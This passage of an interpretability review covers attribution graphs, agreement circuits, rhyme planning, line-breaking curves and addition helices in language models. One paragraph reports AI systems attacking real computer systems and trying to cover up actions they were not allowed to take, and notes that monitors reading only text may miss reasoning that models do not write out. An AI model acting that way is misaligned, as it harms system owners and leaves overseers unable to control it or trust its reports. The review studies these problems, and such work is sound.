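where a is the source's strength, d its decoder direction, e the target's encoder vector, and P a matrix for what happens to d on the way. (A cross-layer feature has a decoder direction for each layer it writes to, and the edge adds up their contributions.) The formula that Dunefsky and colleagues gave for two transcoder features is the simplest case, in which nothing happens to d on the way.

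If the two features are on different tokens, an attention head has to carry the information. A normalisation step first rescales each token's vector. The head then gives each earlier token a weight, multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix, and takes a weighted sum of the results. The weights and scaling factors depend nonlinearly on the activations, so *Circuit Tracing* holds them at the values they had on the prompt, which makes P an ordinary matrix. Effects that pass through other MLPs don't count towards the edge, because other features carry them and have their own edges.

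For example, the source could be a plural-noun feature on "secretaries" with strength 3 and direction (1, 0), and the target could be a plural-verb feature on "car" with encoder vector (−0.2, 1.5). One attention head connects them.

1. The source writes 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0).
2. Normalisation on "secretaries" divides this by 2, giving (1.5, 0).
3. The head's matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), so the result is (0, 3).
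4. The head on "car" gives "secretaries" a weight of 0.4, leaving (0, 1.2).
5. Normalisation on "car" divides this by 0.8, giving (0, 1.5).
6. The dot product with (−0.2, 1.5) is 2.25, which is the edge.

The edges into a feature, plus its constant, add up exactly to its input. Suppose the plural-verb feature's input is 1.5. If singular-noun features on "car" contribute −0.6, error nodes contribute 0.35 and the constant is −0.5, the remaining edges contribute 2.25. This sum describes only the original prompt. Strengthening the plural-noun feature might also change the attention weight of 0.4, but the edge is calculated with that weight held fixed.

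### Agreement in Pythia-70M

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues replaced every node outside it with that node's average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every node has its average value. Averaged over four types of sentence, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. These figures leave out the earliest layers, where features respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

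For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move this information to the clause's end. The circuit was small enough for a person to read, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

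An incomplete circuit can still be useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier, built on Pythia-70M, to tell biographies of male professors from biographies of female nurses, so it could use gender instead of profession. They found 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

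Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied agreement in Pythia-70M again, using many of the same sentences. They measured the model's preference over 367 pairs of verbs, because a feature that favours "is" over "are" might reflect tense instead of number. They also set features to realistic new values instead of relying on slopes. They defined the strength of a link as the fraction of the target feature's usual difference between singular and plural sentences that appears when only the source feature changes. If a target feature is normally at 4 in plural sentences and 0 in singular ones, and falls to 1 when the source takes its singular value, the link has a strength of 0.75. The link from a plural-noun feature on the subject to a plural-verb feature on the last token also had an average strength of 0.75.

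Information about whether the noun is singular or plural reaches the last token either directly from the noun or indirectly through the token just after it, such as "that". Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the most important effect of a plural noun is to suppress a feature that otherwise promotes singular verbs. On the indirect route, the plural noun suppresses a feature that would otherwise suppress a plural-verb feature.

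This route also helps explain an error in verb agreement. In "The boys that the mother …", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the model copies the plural-verb feature for "boys" onto every token of the clause, where it competes with the singular noun. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed this feature from the last token, the model's preference for singular verbs increased.

Nearly all the noun features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found were stronger on plural nouns than on singular ones. Lowering such a feature on a plural noun also had more effect than raising it on a singular noun. For the strongest feature in Pythia-70M's token embeddings, in sentences with a relative clause, the effect was 0.64 for lowering and 0.21 for raising. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

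They report similar results for the token embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, but Llama's results fit the pattern only partly. Its main number feature marks plurals, yet raising the feature had more effect (0.69) than lowering it (0.46). The SAE could also contribute to the pattern, because if its constant vector already contains the more common value, singular, only plurals need a feature.

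Their work also shows that searching for circuits by slopes can miss important features. The search found three plural-noun features in one type of sentence but only one of them in another, although full-sized changes showed that the other two had strong effects there as well. In the larger models, it missed important features altogether, and Solinsky and Pakhomov had to test every embedding feature in turn.

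The other problem was with a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when researchers raised its strength on the last token. In ordinary sentences with a relative clause, its strength followed the noun inside the clause instead of the main subject, so the model wasn't using it for agreement with the subject. An intervention can show that a feature can change the output, but researchers also have to check that the feature varies in the right way when nobody intervenes.

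### Two-step recall and rhyme

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that promote the answer "Austin". A separate path ran from the word "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals. There were also edges straight from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised link between the two cities as well as working out the state first.

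The researchers tested the intermediate step in Claude itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Georgia features changed it to "Atlanta". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of the inserted state.

The rhyme experiment tested whether the model chooses a word before it has to write it. Given a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit". When they also added features for "green", it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The earlier words of the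 line also changed to fit the new ending, so the features on the line break influence both the final word and the words leading up to it.

These are selected successes, and the researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also grouped related features by hand to make the graphs readable, so "Texas" in the graph stands for several features. If an autoencoder has divided a curve among many features, as happened with the curve Claude uses to decide where to break a line, the graph can show one operation as many small edges.

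### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes affect the model's behaviour, but nobody knows what they represent. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in activations. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The errors can be much larger in bigger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that, on its prompts, the SAEs for Gemma-2-2b left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22 (counting from 0).

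The edges are calculated with attention patterns held fixed, so a graph can show what a head carried from "secretaries" to the last token, but not why the head gave more weight to "secretaries" than to "car". Giving more weight to the right noun is much of the problem in subject-verb agreement. The slopes that Marks and colleagues use include effects that pass through the attention patterns, but combine them with all the others.

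Solinsky and Pakhomov tried to explain why one attention head attended to the subject by training SAEs on the head's queries and keys, which set its attention weights. They removed the SAE's 1,024 features from the query one at a time. About 11.0% of the removals cut the link between the plural noun and the plural verb by more than half, but so did 11.6% of removals of random directions. The features therefore explained the head's attention to the subject no better than random directions did. SAEs trained on the head's values, the vectors it copies, were more useful. In sentences with a relative clause, a single value feature often accounted for more than half of a link.

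A graph also describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. With the error nodes added and the attention patterns held fixed, the replacement gives exactly the original output on the prompt. Without these adjustments, it is much less accurate. In *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same most likely next token as the original about half the time.

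Even a replacement model that matched the original's outputs perfectly could compute them by different steps. Suppose the original model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A cross-layer transcoder could learn one feature that detects A and writes both B and C. The graph would then show A leading directly to C, although changing B in the original model would change C. This is why the experiments on Dallas and on the rhyme had to use the original model.

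### Are circuits consistent and specific?

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, most of it should recur across examples of the task, and removing it should damage that task more than others. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including two-digit addition, logical expressions and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They defined each task's circuit as the units whose estimated effects ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples.

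They measured consistency as the average share of an example's list that the task circuit covers. To measure specificity, they set a task's own circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy, then subtracted the average drop when they zeroed the other tasks' circuits instead. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2b, the only model in which they also tested SAE features.

| Unit | Consistency | Specificity (share of original accuracy) |
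|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Whole components have low specificity largely because they are so large. Gemma-2-2b has only 26 MLPs, and each example's list can hold 24 components. On every task, MLPs filled between 20 and 24 of those slots on average, so the circuits could not differ much. MLPs are a much smaller share of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but they still made up 14 of the 17 components that appeared in all six task circuits.

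SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of their advantage in consistency came from addition, where consistency was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 13% and 10%. The feature circuits were also not cleanly separate. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 55% to 100% of its original value on addition, the science questions and a task about the colours of objects, but removing another task's circuit still reduced it by about 26% to 31%.

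Low consistency could mean that the model handles each example differently, or that the SAE splits one concept into several features. Solinsky and Pakhomov found separate plural features for people, for objects, and for words related to art and religion. A circuit for "The dancers near the car" might therefore share few noun features with one for "The lamps near the car", even if the model treats both plurals the same way. Li and Subramani tested whether splitting was the cause by using SAEs with four times as many features on three tasks. Consistency stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third, addition. Further splitting therefore made little difference, but the smaller SAEs may already have split the relevant concepts.

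In one task, the features shared across examples were the less important part of the circuit. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

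The estimation method also matters, and can affect a circuit diagram more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared a method that averages slopes, much as Marks and colleagues do, with one that holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, as an attribution graph does. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of whole components overlapped by only 0.23 on average, measured as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for two different tasks, both found by averaging slopes, overlapped by 0.56.

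### Should the nodes be neurons instead?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of the hidden units inside MLPs are as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Smaller circuits used to be one argument for using SAE features as nodes, because Marks and colleagues needed far fewer features than neurons. The neurons in their comparison were single coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs, which need not be meaningful.

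Li and Subramani found that feature circuits in Gemma-2-2b were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, averaging 226 units instead of 2,242. However, their set-up favours this result because each example's list held 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but only 10% of the features whose strength differed between the two inputs, which came to between 1,100 and 3,100 features.

Researchers at Goodfire now argue for using neurons as units of analysis more generally. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that MLP neurons are sparse, that their activity is predictable, and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in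 the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that shaped the superposition view. With the same size and training data but a later, improved architecture, 99 to 100% were. If the hypothesis holds for language models, researchers could trace circuits without training a replacement model, which would remove the error nodes and the doubts about whether the replacement works like the original. They would still have to explain the attention patterns.

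### Where the programme stands

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also now prioritises describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

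A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. The need to understand what happens inside models has also become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this. Anthropic already bases production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey writes that they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

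Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is one of the newer tools. It averages, over many tokens, how small changes at one layer affect what comes later. The result is a single linear map for reading out the concepts at that layer. In October 2026, Anthropic described a version that first groups similar activations and gives little weight to the groups with poor readouts. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. On the Dallas prompt, a tool like this might show "Texas" at a middle layer, but it wouldn't show which features produced it or which later features used it.

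## How does a model compute with curved representations?

An attribution graph holds attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why an attention head gives more weight to one token than to another. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains this for one behaviour, how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text, by showing how the model matches one curve with another.

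Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To continue such a document, a model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word won't fit. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", takes 9 characters with its space, so the line has to break. If the text gives the atomic number as 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model receives only tokens, with no information about where they fall on the page, so it has to work out the number of characters so far, the width of the lines and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

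### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed the newlines and inserted new ones at word boundaries so that no line was longer than a set width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

They then searched a crosscoder with 10 million features and found ten, in layers one and two, whose average strength changed smoothly with the number of characters since the last newline. Each responds to a range of counts, and usually two are active at once. On the word "called", for example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. The ranges are wider for higher counts.

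To see whether the ten features tile a single curve, the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The curve is one-dimensional but lies in a space of about six dimensions. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from only the ten features, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

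A linear probe can also predict the count, with an R² of 0.985. This is consistent with a curved representation, because a probe would do equally well on a steadily climbing helix by using only the height. The curve is an average, and single activations scatter around it. Probes that estimate the count from one activation have a typical error of 5 characters.

### Why the curve ripples

Storing 150 counts along a curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between using a straight line and using 150 orthogonal directions. A straight line would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise, and the normalisation steps in a transformer rescale long vectors. Orthogonal directions would avoid this problem but require 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues show that the curve's ripples result from fitting it into only a few dimensions.

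Suppose the ideal is for each count to be similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, and suppose for simplicity that the counts run around a circle. The matrix of similarities is then circulant, like the one for the months, so its eigenvectors are again waves. A narrow peak in similarity needs many waves of nearly equal weight, but five dimensions have room only for a constant and the two slowest pairs. With equal weights, two counts an angle θ apart have a cosine similarity of

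(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at θ = 0° and 0 at 72°. It falls to −0.25 near 105° and climbs back to 0.2 at 180°. The researchers call the rebound "ringing", and found it in the average activations, the probes and the feature decoder directions. Ringing is the same thing as interference between features in superposition.

Ripples also appeared in a simulation where each of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled the rest. However, Haiku's computation relies on a linear map that slides a curve along itself, and the simulated curves generally don't allow this. If a curve is built from waves, a linear map can slide it by rotating each wave's plane by the right amount. Haiku's curve is close to this kind, since waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

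### How attention heads build the count

The count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers, whose outputs affect it four times as much as those of the MLPs. The heads start from the length of each token, which the token embeddings already represent. Five heads in the first layer are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers raise this to 0.97.

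Each of these heads attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then covers up to eight recent tokens. Tokens average about 4 characters, so full attention on the newline indicates a line of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters, while no attention on it indicates at least 12 tokens, or about 48 characters. The head writes a vector that favours the corresponding character counts, with a correction if the tokens it covers are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points in the line.

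The output of a single first-layer head moves along a nearly straight line, so one head can't produce the curve alone. Suppose one head's output moves along the first axis as the count goes from 15 to 50, and another's moves along the second axis as it goes from 50 to 80. Their sum moves along the first axis, then turns onto the second. With more heads, the path has more bends. Second-layer heads work similarly but can also use the first layer's estimate, which makes the count more precise.

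The model seems to measure the width of earlier lines in much the same way, with a partly different set of heads. How it combines the widths of several earlier lines into one is unknown. It might use the longest line or a running average.

### Rotating one curve onto another

Each newline token has its own features for the length of the line it ended. The current token has the character count. To find out how much room is left, an attention head has to compare the two, and it does so through its ordinary attention score:

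score = (query of the current token) · (key of the newline)

The query is the current token's activation multiplied by one matrix, and the key is the newline's activation multiplied by another. Together, the two matrices can rotate one curve relative to the other before the dot product compares the curves.

A simple circle shows how this works. Let each character take up 2° on a circle of radius 1. A count of 42 is then at 84°, or (0.105, 0.995), and a width of 50 is at 100°, or (−0.174, 0.985). Their dot product is cos 16° = 0.961. Without any rotation, it would reach its maximum of 1 only when the count equalled the width, by which time the line would be full. Now suppose the head rotates the count forward by 16°, the equivalent of 8 characters:

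- first coordinate: 0.961 × 0.105 − 0.276 × 0.995 = −0.174
- second coordinate: 0.276 × 0.105 + 0.961 × 0.995 = 0.985

The rotated count lines up exactly with the width, so the score is 1. For any count i and width k, the score is cos(2° × (k − i − 8)), so it peaks when 8 characters remain. The same rotation works for 80-character lines, where the score peaks at a count of 72. If both numbers lay along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep rising with the count instead of peaking at a particular gap.

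The peak on this circle is broad. With 13 characters left instead of 8, the score is still cos 10° = 0.985. On a faster circle, with 8° per character, it would drop to cos 40° = 0.77, but that circle repeats every 45 characters. Together, the two circles give a sharper, unambiguous peak, so the extra dimensions of a rippled curve help with comparison as well as storage.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe in Haiku for each count and each width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width were most similar when the two were equal, but their cosine similarity was still only about 0.25. After the directions had passed through the query and key matrices of a head they call a boundary head, the similarity reached almost 1, and it peaked where the count was slightly below the width. The boundary head therefore gives the newline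 more weight as the line fills up. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

A single boundary head can't reliably measure how many characters remain. One, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, each with a different rotation. In this head's set, the second head's output changes most between 5 and 15 characters and the third's between 10 and 20, which covers the ranges where the first is uninformative. Each head's output is nearly a straight line, but their sum is an evenly spaced curve, mostly in two dimensions. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must supply the curvature.

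### Does the next word fit?

The last step combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. About 90% of the way through the model, the average activations for these two quantities vary in nearly orthogonal subspaces. If the remaining space is the horizontal coordinate and the word's length is the vertical one, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4). The line should break when the length is greater than the space, so a straight diagonal boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. If both quantities were in the same direction, the model would have only their sum. It couldn't distinguish "tin" with 8 characters left, which fits, from an 8-character word with 4 characters left, which doesn't, because both sums are 12.

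On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen place where a newline belongs above a randomly chosen place where it doesn't 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word. The straight boundary is also only part of the mechanism, since it doesn't explain how Haiku handles words made of several tokens.

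### Changing the count and distracting the heads

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count curve by setting the curve's subspace to zero at one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline but hardly changed elsewhere.

They also replaced the count on the "aluminum" text. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, on the last two tokens and at three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions containing the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining also changed the newline prediction.

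These experiments show that the model depends on the subspace to place line breaks. They are weaker evidence of what the subspace measures, because the average activation at a count of 20 also reflects other things typical of that point in a line, such as the number of tokens since the newline. The replacement may therefore change more than the character count.

Looking at what the counting heads do in other texts led to a different kind of test. Some heads that normally look back from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", a marker in git diffs (records of changes to code). In a diff, it could make sense to start counting somewhere other than the newline. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. This is good evidence that the researchers understood part of the mechanism, because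 they used it to find an error nobody had seen.

They then tried 180 two-character strings. The original probability of a newline was 0.79, and most strings reduced it moderately but left the newline as the top prediction. A few, mostly code delimiters such as ">>" and "}}", had a large effect. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline generally reduced its probability more. The "@@" trick also misled Haiku when it was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

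### Features and curves as two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features and the curves describe the same computation. In the feature description, a boundary head connects each count feature to each width feature with a strength that can be calculated from the head's matrices. In the geometric description, the head rotates a curve. The geometric description is much shorter. If there were ten width features to go with the ten count features, each head would have 100 connection strengths, whereas the geometric description needs only one offset per head. They call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax".

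The researchers still needed the features. They began with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They didn't know to separate the count from the line width, and they didn't expect the width to be stored only on newline tokens. The features led them to both. The features were also confusing, because dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines. Their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted them against known counts and widths in the artificial data.

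The geometric description also covers less of the computation than the feature description. It took a lot of work, and was possible because a character count is easy to define and measure. For the part of the computation that predicts "aluminum" from an atomic number, the researchers relied entirely on features. Even for the count, the two descriptions match only up to the crosscoder's reconstruction error. The interventions can't show which description is more fundamental, because they changed a subspace that both share.

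Crosscoders of different sizes divided the count curve into very similar ranges, with the same gradual widening, so the boundaries between features may not be arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor. They take the result as a sign that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues warned about doesn't happen here. Some features did split, however. Three covered roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at all line widths, another mainly in long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

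### Do other models count in the same way?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on open models. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place. It also fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer. The table shows the best layer for each model and how much of the variance in that layer's average activations is accounted for by the first three principal components.

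| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe R² (layer) | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 (6) | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.74 (3) | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.72 (6) | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 (5) | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 (11) | 93.9% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-410M does far better than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech thinks the training data matters more. Having a count that the probe can read also isn't enough for a model to predict newlines well. The probe works slightly better on Pythia-160M than on Pythia-410M, but Pythia-160M predicts far fewer newlines.

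In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the averages make one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. SAE features in Llama and Gemma respond to different stretches of the line, as in Haiku. But T-Tech used only one line width, 150 characters, so the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, and the probes can't be used to determine which of the two the model represents. Many ordered lists also produce a single turn over their whole range, as the months and years showed. GPT-2's averages make a rough turn too, though it can barely do the task. T-Tech didn't look for boundary heads or intervene on the curve, so the reproduction supports the representation in Haiku but doesn't test the rotation.

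In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar geometry in four other ordered quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in a table, and the size of numbers. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For brackets and table columns, the first principal component of the averages explained over 90% of the variance in all three models. Indentation needed two or three components to reach 90%, and the size of numbers needed four or five, with no clear order.

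They describe the first result as a replication of the curve in Haiku, but the averages vary almost entirely along one axis, so they form something close to a straight line. For brackets in Gemma-2-2B, the evidence for even a line is weak. The average for depth 0 points in a different direction from the rest, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. That outlier alone would be enough to give the first component most of the variance. The SAE features are better evidence of an ordering, since one rises steadily with depth and another peaks at the greatest depth.

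Bassi and Tomar propose that simple geometry appears when a token's identity reveals the value. Their two simplest cases don't fit this proposal very well. A closing bracket can occur at any depth, and a column separator looks the same in every column, so the model has to use earlier tokens to work out the depth or the column.

To look for rotation, they gave each attention head a "twist score", which is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the averages before and after applying the head's query matrix. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's high-scoring heads scrambled the order. But a pure rotation would score 0 because it leaves all distances unchanged. The score detects stretching and squashing, and it ignores the keys, which a boundary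 head compares with the queries. It therefore isn't evidence for or against the mechanism in Haiku.

They also replaced the three main directions of each representation with those from a token with a different value. In Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the indentation probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing random directions had no effect. The information is therefore concentrated in these directions. As they point out, the test measures the probe's output, so it is an open question whether the model's own predictions depend on the same directions.

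### When a model has the count but gets the answer wrong

Models also make mistakes when they have to state a count. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), seven models correctly answered between about 30% and 89% of questions about the length of a list. A probe at the last layer recovered the true count in 92 to 98% of cases. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe was still right 85 to 96% of the time, compared with at most 26% for always guessing the most common count. A second probe, trained to predict the wrong number the model was about to give, identified that number only 40 to 76% of the time.

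So the true count was often easier to read from the activation than the model's own answer was. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* finds a similar pattern in single-digit counting. It traces the count to the final layer and locates the failure in the step that turns the activation into an output token.

Geometry may explain why models make more errors on larger counts. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with about 30 billion parameters. Small counts formed clean, well-separated paths in the residual stream, but at high counts the average activations for neighbouring numbers were three to six times closer together. When they suppressed parts of the late MLPs, accuracy on high counts rose by up to 20%, and accuracy on low counts did not change. This intervention links the errors to late processing more directly than a probe could.

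A probe can succeed where the model fails because researchers train it specifically to separate these counts, while the model's output step has to use the same weights for every kind of text. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, the probe worked for counts between those in its training data but not beyond them, so it hadn't found a general number line. Its success also doesn't show that the output step uses the directions the probe found.

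### Adding numbers on a helix

A boundary head always rotates a curve by the same amount, which a fixed matrix can do. Addition is harder. To add b to a on a circle, the model has to rotate a by an angle that depends on b. If the two numbers are at angles A and B, the coordinates of the sum are

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Each term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. No linear map can compute these products, so the computation needs a nonlinear part of the model.

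Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found evidence for this kind of rotation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled each number from 0 to 99 as a point on the generalised helix described earlier, with one straight direction and four circles. To test the helix in GPT-J, they ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's version of a different number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. The largest rise at any layer was 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the complete activation and 6.13 with the first nine principal components. The helix also has nine coordinates, so it captured what GPT-J uses for addition better than the same number of highest-variance directions did. The principal components did better on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so GPT-J's representation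 of numbers has some structure that the helix leaves out.

In GPT-J, the computation runs in stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the second stage uses the formulas above, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. They suggest Llama's gated MLPs may be the reason. In a gated MLP, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other.

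As described earlier, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18, and only later maps the result back onto the circle of months. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in that layer's MLP, about 0.2% of the total. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they instead kept these 28 and removed the rest of the layer's neurons, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the remaining errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers probably missed some neurons for the longest periods.

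The neurons fall into groups, each of which handles one period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same study, describes the groups as solving small addition problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 10 has 6 at 216° and 8 at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same as 144°, the position of 4. The circle of period 5 also gives 4, and the circle of period 2 gives 0, which means the sum is even. The answer could therefore be 4, 14, 24 and so on. The circle of period 100 is needed only to distinguish between these candidates, which are 36° apart on it. Distinguishing 14 from 15 would take more precision, because they are less than 4° apart.

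The short periods make the answer more precise in practice too. Two of the 28 neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, the model gave more probability to numbers just above or below the right answer.

The neurons may also help explain the missing multiplication. For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the number to be added. Multiplying the sums combines the two, as each term in the formulas requires. But in ordinary addition both sums respond to both numbers, so the match with the formulas is looser. The heads in Haiku compare two curves in a single dot product, whereas each of these neurons contributes a small vector. The vectors in a group add up to one that points at the answer on that group's circle.

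To check that the circles matter, Feucht and colleagues located them using ordinary addition problems, then changed the model's position on the circles while it answered questions about months. The model named the month that matched the new sum. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to get this result, and Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete. At their normal size, the circles may be only part of what later layers use. It is also not known how those layers convert a sum such as 14 into February, a step the model often gets wrong.

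## Do features combine additively?

An SAE's decoder only adds features together, but the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add numbers multiply their inputs. Features can combine additively in two senses, and an SAE can satisfy one without the other. In the first, the SAE's code is additive, so "yellow shovel" activates the features for "yellow" together with those for "shovel". In the second, the features' effects on the model's output are additive, so the effect of two features together equals the sum of their separate effects.

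### Does a yellow shovel keep the features of a shovel?

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) call the set of features active on an input its signature, and test whether the signature of a combined input is the union of its parts' signatures. They first trained an SAE on artificial activations built from up to 100 known concepts in 50 dimensions, with each concept present at random in 20% of the examples. They then gave the SAE one concept alone, another alone, and both together.

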